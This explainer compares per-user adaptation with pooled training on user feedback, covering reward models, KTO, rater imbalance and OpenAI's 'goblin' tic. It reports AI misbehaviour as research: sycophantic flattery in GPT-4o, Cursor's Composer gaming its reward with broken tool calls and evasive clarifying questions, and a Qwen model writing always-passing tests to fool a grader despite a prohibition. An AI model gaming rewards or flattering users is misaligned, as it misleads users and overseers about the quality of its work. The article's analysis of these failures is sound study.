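# Per-user adaptation and pooled updates: two ways for AI models to learn from user feedback

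## What models learn from their users, and where the lesson is kept

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on large language models, programs that take in text and compute a plausible continuation. What a model writes depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which a company sets by training the model before release. After release, the assistant can still learn from its users. They rate answers, rephrase questions, thank the assistant or give up on it, and the company can use these signals, called deployment feedback, to change how the assistant behaves.

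A company can learn from its users' feedback in two broad ways. In a pooled update, it combines many people's feedback to change the shared model, the single set of weights that serves every user. In per-user adaptation, it keeps what it learns from each person separate and uses it only for that person's answers. A company can do both at once. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has trained on its users' ratings and also offers a memory that carries details about a person from one conversation to the next.

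### From a reaction to a changed model

Companies train a chat model in stages. The first produces a base model, which learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing. Fine-tuning then trains the model on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to typical questions, which shifts its weights towards answers of that kind. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, some procedure gives each one a score called the reward signal, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

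When the score comes from people's judgments, the method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People cannot mark every answer that training produces, so the company trains a second model, a reward model, to imitate their verdicts. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how Meta does this for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators see two replies to the same message and pick the more engaging one. The reward model gives each reply a score r, and the chance that a person prefers reply A to reply B is

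1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two replies with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring reply a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these chances fit the annotators' choices. The reward model can then score replies that no person has read.

A product usually has several reward signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the questions the company tries to cover for ChatGPT: whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they fit its rules, and whether users like them. The weight given to each signal shapes the resulting model.

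Meta repeats the same cycle for each version of its model. After a release, engineers filter and sample users' conversations, annotators compare replies, and the engineers train new reward models, which they use to train the next version. A seven-day test on randomly chosen users then measures whether people use the new version more. Meta went through fifteen versions this way, eight of them after the public launch in July 2024. The twelfth won more than 70% of comparisons when scored by a reward model built on user traffic, but engagement with the product fell. That version had also drifted into heavy emoji use. Reward models only approximate what people prefer, so training can produce replies that score well without being better liked.

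Changing a model's weights is slow and affects every conversation. A company can alter an assistant more quickly by editing the part of the model's input that it controls, because the model also responds to that text. OpenAI did both in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, made it flatter people and encourage impulsive decisions. Late on a Sunday night, the company changed the system prompt, the instructions it places ahead of each conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the earlier weights, which took about 24 hours.

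Per-user adaptation can work through the model's input or its weights. A memory profile is a text summary of a user that the system stores and adds to the model's input when that user writes. A user adapter is a small set of extra weights that the company trains for one user and adds to the frozen shared model. People can read a memory profile but not an adapter, which consists only of numbers.

### What a reaction does not show

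Users of a deployed model give explicit feedback when they press thumbs up or thumbs down or choose between two answers, and implicit feedback when they, for example, keep an edit or send an annoyed follow-up. Explicit ratings are easy to interpret but scarce. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites an earlier estimate that only 1–3% of users give thumbs ratings, and evidence that frequent requests for ratings can make people less satisfied.

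A thumbs up records that one person approved of one answer at that moment, not whether the answer was true or whether acting on it did any good. In Meta's data, Nie and colleagues found that users tended to skip the rating when the assistant asked a clarifying question and to reward the concrete answer that came later. A model that predicts thumbs therefore undervalues the question, even where it made the good answer possible. Users also pressed thumbs up at the end of a chat, amid "thank you" and "have a good night", which rewarded warmth and flattery. The share of positive ratings differed between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model could predict ratings well by recognising the activity and ignoring the quality of the reply. Meta's team kept such predictions out of reinforcement learning. It used two of them, the chance of a thumbs up and the chance that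 the user goes on chatting within ten minutes, only as extra scores when picking good replies for fine-tuning.

A thumbs down is somewhat more informative because it usually means something went wrong, but it doesn't identify the problem. A choice between two answers at least compares responses to the same question, though it still marks one as better when both are wrong.

Implicit feedback is far more plentiful than explicit feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in 109 real conversations. Users rarely praised the previous answer. Much more often they complained, by rephrasing the request, pointing out a mistake, pointing out a mistake and correcting it, or asking for something missing ("Could you label y-axis in this plot?"). From the fifth turn on, nearly every message contained some kind of feedback.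 Praise was also a poor guide to the quality of an answer. In larger samples, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and they included cases where users praised the assistant for not refusing an improper request. In one dataset, many of these requests were attempts to talk the model out of its safety rules, with praise as encouragement.

These messages also need interpreting, which at scale is done by another model. With the best instructions Liu and colleagues tried, GPT-4o-mini was 55% accurate at sorting whole conversations into positive, negative and no feedback, so an assistant that learns from such labels learns partly from errors.

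Users' actions might be cleaner evidence than their words. A polite user who has given up may still type "thanks", but she won't buy what the assistant recommended, and a returned item or cancelled booking shows a mistake that nobody could see at the time. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a study of a small model that learns on the job, raises this possibility but notes that the evidence comes late and that behaviour is also a biased signal. Its rule for verbal feedback is to trust it only when the user can check the result. For example, a user can check a spreadsheet formula in seconds, but not a prediction about whether her business will succeed.

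### Agreement, flattery and tailoring

Approval and merit diverge most easily in that second case. Ana, an invented user, wants to leave her job and open a late-night bakery. She gives a thumbs up to every reply that praises her business plan and rates nothing else. She says in her messages that no bakery in her town opens after six, which is true, and that 200 customers a night is a cautious forecast, for which she has no evidence. She also likes short answers.

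The assistant would be right to agree that the evening market has no competitor, but agreeing about the 200 customers would be sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user when the facts or the user's interests call for something else. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measure this distinction in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. Their method first labels the user's claim, for example as valid, invalid, unsupported, contested or a matter of values, and then places the reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. Inappropriate agreement is endorsing, or failing to challenge, a claim that warrants correction. Harshly attacking a valid claim is a separate error, inappropriate pushback. An automated grader does the labelling, and it matched the majority verdict of three of the researchers on 275 of 299 examples.

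A reply can fail this test even if everything in it is true. In an example from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku that breaks the usual 5-7-5 syllable pattern. The acceptable reply says what works and mentions the pattern, while the unacceptable one offers similar compliments but doesn't mention the pattern. OpenAI wants a "firm sounding board" and warns against "a sponge that doles out praise". The company has since revised the document, and its *Model Release Notes* list clearer guidance on false or unsupported premises under August 2026.

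Giving Ana short answers is harmless tailoring, not flattery or agreement. Such tailoring changes the form of an answer, or settles what an ambiguous question means, without changing the assessment. In one of OpenAI's examples, someone asks for the roster of "the giants", and the assistant lists the San Francisco baseball team because its memory holds a note that the user is a fan.

The boundary is harder to draw when tailoring affects the substance of a response. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, distinguish agreement sycophancy, excessive affirmation of the user's self-image, from perspective sycophancy, excessive mirroring of the user's viewpoint. They concede that what counts as excessive is a value judgment. A news summary can lean towards the reader's politics without endorsing any claim she made, so a test that starts from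 her claims may miss the slant. In an example from OpenAI's document, a frustrated user does not want to hear both sides, and the approved reply agrees to present things from the user's perspective for the rest of that conversation. Whether one sees this as respect for an explicit request or the start of a problem depends on how much weight one gives the request compared with what the user would want on reflection.

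### Four places to keep a lesson

Three questions help trace Ana's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings through any design: whose feedback it uses, where it stores what it learns, and whose answers change.

| Design | Whose feedback | Where the lesson sits | Whose answers change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory profile | One user's | Text in the model's input | That user's |
| User adapter | One user's | Extra weights for that user | That user's |
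| Shared model trained to read user cues | Many users' | Shared weights | Everyone's, in ways that depend on the cues |
| Pooled update without such cues | Many users' | Shared weights | Everyone's, in much the same way |

The third row blurs the contrast between the two designs, because a company can train one model on everybody's feedback and still end up with a model that treats people differently. This is conditional behaviour, which a shared model shows only when its input carries certain cues, such as signs of who the user is. The cues need not be explicit. Jain and colleagues point to earlier work in which language models inferred personality traits from conversations of just 15 turns. Some methods also combine personal and shared learning. Partial pooling, for example, uses a weighted mix of a user's feedback and everyone's to estimate what that user wants.

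Suppose first that the company uses a memory profile. After a week, the stored summary might read: "Planning a late-night bakery. Prefers short replies. Responds well to encouragement." Next month, Ana asks whether she should borrow against her house to pay for the ovens. The system adds the summary before her question, which could make the model more encouraging about the loan. The model's weights haven't changed, so other users' answers stay the same. If the product lets Ana see the note, she can delete it, and it stops affecting later conversations. A user adapter would also affect only her answers, but it would contain no text she could delete.

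Suppose instead that the company pools its users' ratings. Ana's go into a training set with those of many other users, and her own contribution is usually too small to notice. But if enough raters share her habit, the reward model gives higher scores to replies that praise business plans, and training shifts the shared weights. A man in another country who has never rated anything then asks about his plan for a gym and gets a warmer reply than he would have a month earlier. He has no note to read, so he cannot know that other people's ratings had anything to do with it. If the model has also learned to respond to cues in how people write, the extra warmth may reach only those who write like Ana, and a check on the average user could miss it.

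Something like the pooled case has affected real users. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the GPT-4o episode includes user reports that ChatGPT had praised a business idea, and it quotes OpenAI's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI had added thumbs ratings as a new reward signal in that update, but its early explanation was that this and several other changes had combined to cause the behavior.

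Both designs also create feedback loops. Ana's profile affects the replies she gets, the replies affect what she thinks and asks next, and that goes back into her profile. Over time this could produce an echo chamber, where a person mostly receives their own views back and meets fewer and fewer others. Unlike sycophancy, which can occur in a single reply, an echo chamber takes many replies to form. In the pooled design, the loop passes through the people who supply the ratings. Some of them are heavy raters, users who give far more feedback than most and so supply a disproportionate share of the training data.

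If a company keeps what its model learns from each user separate, a user's assistant may come to flatter them and repeat their own opinions back to them, with nobody else in a position to notice. If the company pools everyone's feedback, the habits of a few people who rate constantly may shape the assistant for the many who never rate.

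## How a pooled update counts its users

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent and trains Composer, the model behind that agent, on how people react to its work. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes this training, which is a pooled update that runs almost continuously.

### One training cycle at Cursor

Cursor's editor records what users do with Composer's output. Cursor gathers billions of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, from sessions with the current version of the model and converts them into reward signals. It does not list the signals, though it says that part of the reward comes from the edits Composer makes. Cursor uses the signals to adjust all the model's weights, which produces a new version, or checkpoint. It then runs the checkpoint through a set of tests, including its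 own CursorBench, to catch anything that has got significantly worse. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint and uses people's reactions to it in the next cycle. Each cycle takes about five hours, so users can encounter several versions of Composer in a day.

Cursor wants to train the same model that produced the data, because using data from an older model raises the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Even fresh data is noisy, so training needs large batches to make progress. In a batch that size, one person's reaction has almost no effect on the update unless many others share it or that person supplies a great deal of the data.

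Cursor reports that, in a live comparison behind the editor's Auto setting, an improved version of Composer 1.5 increased edits that stayed in the code by 2.28%, and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13% and response time by 10.3%. Cursor gives no sample sizes or margins of error, so readers cannot tell whether chance could explain the first two gains.

Composer also learned to raise its reward in ways that Cursor did not want, which researchers call reward hacking. Composer acts by issuing tool calls, commands that read a file or run a program. Cursor originally threw away examples with invalid calls, so Composer learned to avoid penalties by issuing broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as bad examples. Composer also earned no penalty for code it did not write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions.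 The share of responses with edits fell until Cursor noticed and changed the reward. Cursor's reward had overvalued clarifying questions, the opposite of the problem with Meta's thumbs data.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such tricks easier to catch than training in a simulation, because real users with work to do complain when the model cheats. That is plausible for a trick that annoys most people or changes a metric the company watches, but a habit that some users reward and the rest tolerate would do neither. The argument also depends on the reward capturing what users want, as the post states, but the post does not specify which users. It describes no limit on how much one person's sessions can contribute, and it mentions plans to tailor Composer to particular organisations.

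### The objective adds up ratings

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) developed the training method KTO because most methods need pairs of answers with one marked as preferred, while real products mostly collect single verdicts of good or bad, such as thumbs ratings. KTO learns from these single verdicts. In their tests on models with 1 to 30 billion weights, it matched or beat direct preference optimisation (DPO), a widely used method that needs pairs.

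For each rated answer, KTO computes a number r, the logarithm of how much more likely the answer has become since training began. If the model is now as likely to write the answer as it was at the start, r is 0. The method compares r with a reference point z, an estimate of how far the model as a whole has drifted. With the default settings, the loss, which training tries to lower, is

thumbs up: 1 − σ(β(r − z))

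thumbs down: 1 − σ(β(z − r))

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), the same S-shaped curve that turns reward scores into chances of being preferred, and β sets how quickly the curve flattens. Training can lower the loss by making approved answers more likely and disapproved ones less likely. Making both kinds more likely doesn't help, because z rises too.

The total loss is the average over all N rated answers. Nothing in the formula refers to the person who gave the rating. If user u gave n_u ratings, the same average can be regrouped by person:

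total loss = sum over users of (n_u / N) × (average loss on that user's ratings)

A user's weight is n_u / N, that user's share of the ratings. Someone who rates 200 answers has 200 times the weight of someone who rates one, and someone who never rates has no weight.

KTO has adjustable weights for a different imbalance, between the numbers of thumbs up and thumbs down. If a dataset has ten thumbs down for every thumbs up, Ethayarajh and colleagues advise counting each thumbs up 10 to 15 times as heavily as each thumbs down. A company could add a similar weight for each person if it knows who gave each rating.

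In an invented example, 1,000 people rate answers that differ only in whether they end with a cheerful sign-off. Of these people, 990 rate once and 10 rate 200 times each. The 10 heavy raters favour the sign-off in 90% of their ratings, and the others favour it in 40% of theirs. The heavy raters supply 2,000 of the 2,990 ratings, or 67%.

| How the company counts | Ratings used | Weight of the ten heavy raters | Approval of the sign-off |
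|---|---|---|---|
| Every rating equally | 2,990 | 67% | 73% |
| At most 20 ratings per person | 1,190 | 17% | 48% |
| At most 5 ratings per person | 1,040 | 5% | 42% |
| Every person equally | 2,990 | 1% | 40.5% |

If each rating is a choice between a reply with the sign-off and one without, the reward model formula converts these shares into scores. Counting every rating equally gives the sign-off a lead of about 1.0 point, so training pushes the model to use it with everyone. Counting every person equally puts the sign-off about 0.4 points behind, so training pushes the model to drop it, even though people's preferences are the same. Any cap of 24 ratings or fewer keeps approval under 50% here.

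A cap of five discards 65% of the data, which is a serious loss when ratings are scarce. Counting every person equally keeps every rating and gives each one from a heavy rater less weight, but it gives more weight to people whose single rating may have been a mistake. A company might reasonably choose a rule in between. None of these rules accounts for people who never rate. If the thousand raters are 2% of the product's users, other people's ratings will determine whether the remaining 49,000 get the sign-off.

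The S-curve limits the damage a little, because once training has made an approved habit much more likely, further approval adds almost nothing. But the flattening also works against users who disagree, because KTO gives a rating little influence when the model has moved far from what the rater wants. Ethayarajh and colleagues present this as protection against mislabelled data, though they grant that it could also cause KTO to ignore important feedback that is hard to learn. They also prove that when raters contradict each other about the same two answers, KTO's default setting shifts the model towards the majority's choice, while DPO can sometimes favour the minority's. The majority here is a majority of the feedback, which in the example means the 73% of ratings that favour the sign-off, even though a typical person does not favour it.

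### When raters disagree

Even if everyone rated equally often, a company would have to combine tastes that conflict. A standard reward model assumes that one score per answer explains everybody's choices, apart from random noise. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, asked what such a model learns when this assumption is false. They define hidden context as anything that affects a rater's choice but is not in the reward model's input. The rater's identity is hidden context, because companies combine the ratings anonymously.

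They proved that the reward model then ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by how often, on average, it beats the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data and comparisons between randomly chosen pairs of answers.

Suppose that 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
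|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B ranks first, although 60% of raters prefer A to B. Fitting the standard formula to these choices gives scores of about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C. With those scores, the model would predict that 58% of raters prefer B to A, but only 40% do. The weak answer C causes the reversal, because B always beats it and A beats it only 60% of the time. If the company had never shown anyone C, A would have ranked first. The ranking therefore depends partly on which answers the company compares.

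People could reasonably disagree about whether B should win. A beats every other answer head to head, which makes it a Condorcet winner, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists passing over a Condorcet winner among Borda's known failures. But 40% of raters put A last, while B is nobody's last choice. A company that wants few users to get an answer they dislike might well choose B.

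Siththaranjan and colleagues worry more about how strongly people feel. In their example, a college-admissions chatbot learns from customers who mostly come from high-income families. Most of these customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. The majority gains a little convenience, while the students who need the grant may not find out how to pay for college. Comparisons record which answer a person prefers but not how much it matters to them, and the researchers prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. They also show that the standard method ranks answers correctly by average benefit if people disagree in the same way and to the same degree about every answer. They caution that giving more weight to strong feelings could be dangerous, because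 some people hold extreme ones.

Borda count also rewards tactical voting. In the example, suppose the 60% who want A claim to prefer C to B. B's average drops to 40%, C's rises to 50%, and A wins with 60%. Few ordinary users would think of this, but an organised group might.

The comparison with elections has limits. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* cites an argument by Dai and Fleisig that an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can write any number of answers and changes as the data comes in. Users who give feedback also don't get one vote each, as they would in an election. The 60% and 40% in the table are shares of comparisons, so a user who makes 200 comparisons votes 200 times.

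A company can detect some of this disagreement without knowing who rated what. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that output a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tested them on a public Anthropic dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version, the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained on only the helpfulness ratings, 77% with only the harmlessness ratings, and 53% with both. A company can tell from the drop that the ratings follow different standards, but not who holds each standard or how many people do.

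### Who rates, and how often

Studies have consistently found that users rate few interactions. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied the coding assistant in Cider, an editor that Google's own developers use. It sampled 372 people who had made more than ten requests over nine weeks. They sent about 36,000 messages and pressed thumbs up or down on roughly 200 of the replies, or 0.6%. Only 2% of conversations received any rating.

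Nam and colleagues used another model to judge the tone of each message and found satisfaction or frustration in about 8% of them, though the labels matched human judgment only 75% of the time. Such implicit feedback doesn't represent users equally either. The researchers set their ten-request threshold at the median level of use, and people above it sent an average of 97 messages each, so the busier half of users must have sent roughly nine-tenths of the messages. Cursor's method learns from sessions without waiting for a button press, so it gives the most weight to heavy users instead of the people who rate most often.

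The rate is even lower in Meta's general chatbot, where users can leave a heart on a reply. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of replies receive one. Hearts are most common in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing. The team trained a reward model to predict hearts from a million examples, and raised the share of hearted replies in that data to 10%, about a hundred times their share in real use. This is a normal way to teach a model about rare events, but it also amplifies whatever the few users who leave hearts have in common.

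Users often leave a heart at the end of a chat, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. When Meta gave hearts a modest weight as a reward in training a chat model, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0%. With three times that weight, it reached 2.8%. The most heavily trained version sometimes repeated its goodbyes turn after turn, even when the user had typed gibberish. The average score from a separate helpfulness reward model fell by 4% at the lower weight and 16% at the higher. In a live test, hearts rose by 9.7% at the lower weight and 28% at the higher. The larger gain amounts to only 28 extra hearts per 100,000 prompts, and everyone else in that test group got the same change in the model's manner.

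The people who rate may not be typical users either. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, warns that raters are self-selected and may be more likely to rate exchanges that went notably well or notably badly. Users' messages also sound dissatisfied more often than pleased, by about seven to one in the Google study. Nam and colleagues suggest this is because users need to write again to improve a poor answer but often don't need to reply to a good one.

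Public evidence on how unevenly people rate is much thinner. No provider of a major assistant appears to have published how its ratings are spread across users, so nobody outside can say whether the invented ten heavy raters are an exaggeration. The closest available data comes from websites where volunteers compare AI outputs. *3D Arena* (2025) reports 123,243 votes from 8,096 people on a site for comparing computer-generated 3D objects. The median voter cast 8 votes and the mean was 15.2, which suggests that some people voted far more than most. The 3.7% who cast more than 50 votes, about 300 people, must have supplied at least 12% of all votes and could have supplied more than half. The site's operators describe participation as broad and not concentrated in a few "super voters", but the published figures are not enough to tell whether that is right. For chat models, *Chatbot Arena* (2024)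 gives only totals of around 240,000 votes from over 90,000 people. The average is under three votes each, which is consistent with everybody voting two or three times or with a few hundred people voting hundreds of times.

The companies say whether they use ratings, but not how they weigh them. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, as of August 2026, says that ChatGPT users can opt out of having their conversations used for training, but that if they then rate a reply, the company may still train on that entire conversation. Users who opt out are therefore represented only by the chats they felt strongly enough to rate.

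Anthropic has a similar rule for consumers. According to *Is my data used for model training?*, when a user presses thumbs up or thumbs down, the company stores the whole related conversation for up to five years and may train on it. According to a help page of the same name for business customers, Anthropic does not train on their data by default, except for conversations that users rate. An organisation's owner can switch the rating buttons off.

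In both versions, Anthropic says it de-links feedback from the user's ID before using it and does not combine it with the person's other conversations. This protects privacy but makes it harder to limit people to five ratings each, because a company has to know which ratings came from the same person. Anthropic could apply a limit before removing the ID, or replace the ID with a random code, but it mentions neither on these pages.

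### Discounting careless raters

Some ratings don't reflect a real opinion, because a user who wants to get on with a task may click whichever answer is easier to reach. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) points out that a single careless vote looks just like an arbitrary choice between two equally good answers. A careless user may be easier to spot, because a user's votes together give a ranking of models that can be compared with other users' rankings.

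Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, turned this idea into a statistical model. The company shows a user two answers from two different models, A and B, where A is usually better. Let p be the share of all people who would prefer A's answer to a given question. The model says that user j picks A's answer with probability

1/2 + η_j × (p − 1/2)

The number η_j, between 0 and 1, measures how attentive user j is. If people would prefer A's answers 74% of the time on average, a fully attentive user (η = 1) picks A in 74% of comparisons, a half-attentive user (η = 0.5) in 62%, and a user clicking at random (η = 0) in 50%. The company cannot observe η, so it estimates it with an algorithm. The algorithm starts with a guess about how attentiveness varies among users, works out from each person's choices how attentive that person probably is, updates the guess, and repeats until the estimates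 stop changing much.

A user's choices alone are not enough to determine how attentive the user is. Someone who picks A 60% of the time might be fully attentive if 60% of people prefer A, or barely attentive (η = 0.2) if everyone does. Cai and Li therefore assume that the company knows how often people prefer A and that this rate is the same for all users. They think experts could establish the rate by judging a few tens of comparisons.

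Cai and Li tested the method on simulated users, typically 400 of them making 50 choices each. A reward model made the careful choices, and coin flips made the careless ones. They trained one model on all the choices and another on those of the 80% of users with the highest estimated attentiveness. In all four main comparisons, the model trained on the filtered choices beat the untrained model more often, with gains of one to six percentage points (for example, from 58% to 64%). When both answers in a choice came from the same model, filtering made no difference (59% either way), since attentive and careless users then choose alike. Real people may be careless in ways other than choosing at random, such as reading short answers and skipping long ones, and Cai and Li acknowledge that attentiveness could vary with the question.

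The method solves a different problem from the cap, and the two can have opposite effects. Estimating attentiveness takes many choices per person. If careful users pick A 74% of the time, fifty choices separate a careful user (about 37 picks of A) from a random one (about 25) fairly well, but a single choice provides almost no information. One rule that Cai and Li propose keeps a user only when the company is 95% sure that the person's attentiveness is above some threshold. In the invented group of a thousand, this rule would drop all 990 people who rated once, unless the company already believed nearly everyone was careful. The ten heavy raters would stay if they read the answers properly, and approval of the sign-off would be 90%.

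The model also defines care as agreement with the population. Someone who reads every word but prefers the weaker model's plainer answers will pick A less than half the time, and the estimate will group that person with users who choose at random. When users' questions differ too much for one figure to fit everyone, Cai and Li suggest grouping similar users first or taking the questions into account.

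## How a habit rewarded in one group spreads to everyone

A cap on ratings limits how much each person contributes to a pooled update, but it doesn't change who gets the updated model. A company could collect feedback only from people who use a playful chat setting and still change the answers everyone gets.

A habit rewarded in one group can spread because a language model uses the same weights for every user and every task, from writing a joke to calculating tax. An instruction such as "be playful" changes only the input. Rewarding a playful answer in training adjusts the weights, which then help compute every later answer, with or without the instruction. Companies also train their models on the models' own answers, so a habit can pass from one round of training to the next.

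### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case in which both of these seem to have happened. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked the team to include those words. Since the launch, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in metaphors. OpenAI did not find the increase especially alarming.

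After GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, some users complained that "goblin" was turning up in "almost every conversation", Gizmodo reported. OpenAI looked again and found that the word was concentrated among people who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Its system prompt described the model as a playful mentor and told it to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, about 78 times the rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI reasoned that the word would have spread more evenly if the model had simply picked up an internet trend.

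The prompt explained part of this, but mentions of goblins also seemed to be increasing from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected its training. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that the model had written to the same tasks during reinforcement learning, some with "goblin" or "gremlin" and some without. The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, it tended to give higher scores to the answers with these words. OpenAI does not say how much higher the scores were.

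This explained the goblins in Nerdy conversations, but a third of the mentions came from conversations without that personality. OpenAI therefore tracked how often the model used the words during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. As mentions rose with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it, although OpenAI had applied the reward only with the prompt.

Goblin mentions can rise in "the same relative proportion" with and without the Nerdy personality and still appear mostly in Nerdy responses. Suppose ChatGPT writes a million responses, 25,000 of them with the Nerdy personality, and goblins appear in 78 of every 10,000 Nerdy responses and 1 of every 10,000 others. That makes 195 mentions in Nerdy responses and about 98 in the rest. If both rates double, Nerdy users see 195 more mentions, and people who never chose the personality see about 98 more.

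A simple mechanism would produce this pattern, though OpenAI doesn't propose it. A language model gives every possible next word a score, and each word's probability is proportional to e^score. If training adds d to a rare word's score in all contexts, the word becomes about e^d times as likely in each of them. With d = 0.69, a word that was more common in playful answers than in tax advice becomes about twice as likely in both.

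OpenAI describes a loop with five steps:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers happen to contain a distinctive verbal tic.
3. The model uses the tic more often in the answers it writes during training.
4. OpenAI uses some of the model's answers as examples for fine-tuning.
5. The model becomes even more likely to produce the tic.

The fourth step matters because fine-tuning trains the model to copy its examples as good answers. If an example contains "goblin" but no Nerdy prompt, the model learns to use the word with people who never asked for a playful tone. OpenAI doesn't say how many examples lacked the prompt, but it found many containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for the next model, GPT-5.5. It also found that mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics, while most mentions of frogs were justified.

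OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and mentions of goblins dropped in GPT-5.4 Thinking, the version that reasons at length before answering. OpenAI also removed the reward signal that favoured goblins and filtered out training data that contained creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it used creature words more than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality.

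The habit also appeared in work that had little to do with playful chat. Some people ran GPT-5.5 through OpenClaw, a tool that lets AI agents operate a computer, and reported that the model kept calling software bugs "gremlins" and "goblins", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s ‘goblin’ problem*. OpenAI staff noticed the same thing in Codex. As with the flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI added an instruction that it could change without retraining. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) quotes the instruction, which forbids talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless it is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. OpenAI does not appear to have published goblin figures for later models, so outsiders can't tell how well the changes to training worked.

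The goblin case is good evidence that a reward applied in a small part of a product can change answers elsewhere. It does not show that heavy raters can cause such a change, because OpenAI wrote the reward itself for an optional setting, and nothing in the account traces it to users' ratings. Training responds only to the score, so if ten heavy raters' fondness for a cheerful sign-off had produced the reward, the sign-off could have spread the same way. The case does not show whether so few people can produce a reward that strong. The account also comes only from OpenAI, which says only that the evidence "suggests" transfer from the Nerdy training. It does not separate the effect of shared weights from the effect of reused answers. Mentions rose without the Nerdy prompt while the rewarded training was still going on, which points to the weights, but the creature words in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning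 data suggest that reuse also contributed.

### How far a habit travels

How far a habit spreads varies a great deal. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) reproduced the goblin case in two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. They fine-tuned each model on answers that always included the word "Goblin", with the same system prompt before every example, and then tested it with different system prompts. They repeated this with 15 training prompts and three other behaviours, including sycophancy, for a total of 120 trained models.

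When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely to other prompts. Qwen mentioned goblins in 56% of answers under the training prompt and 39% under the others, and Llama did so in 60% and 51%. The habit spread less when the training prompt was more unusual. For example, a model trained with a prompt called Playful Mentor, which resembles OpenAI's Nerdy prompt at least in name, mentioned goblins about 62 percentage points more often under that prompt than under the others.

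Zhao and colleagues explain the difference with a default persona, the helpful assistant that a model plays when it has no special instructions. They suggest that this persona influences the model's answers under every prompt, so training with a prompt that evokes something close to it changes what all prompts share, and the habit spreads. Training with a more distant prompt would mostly change something specific to that prompt. To test this, they ran 10,000 web texts through each model under each prompt, averaged the model's internal activity, and measured how far each average was from the one for the default prompt. The farther a prompt was from the default before training, the more the trained habit stayed confined to that prompt, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. They warn that the distance only ranks prompts relative to one another and cannot predict how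 far a given habit will spread.

On this evidence, OpenAI's playful prompt should have mostly confined the talk of goblins to conversations that used it, but it did not. Several differences in training could explain this. Zhao and colleagues taught the habit in a single stage of fine-tuning on fixed examples, while OpenAI used reinforcement learning and then fed some of the model's answers back into training. When the researchers first taught a model to say "Goblin" with no system prompt and then taught it sycophancy under another prompt, the sycophancy spread more widely, and the gap between its rate under the training prompt and under other prompts shrank from 20.7 points to 7.4. Commercial models go through many stages of training, so a habit taught under one prompt may spread more easily in them than in a model that researchers have fine-tuned once.

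Reinforcement learning also spread a habit widely in the same study. The researchers trained Qwen on programming problems with a flawed grader, which the model could fool by writing its own test that always passed. The model cheated in about 50% of its answers with the prompt used in training, and in about 54% with a prompt that explicitly prohibited cheating.

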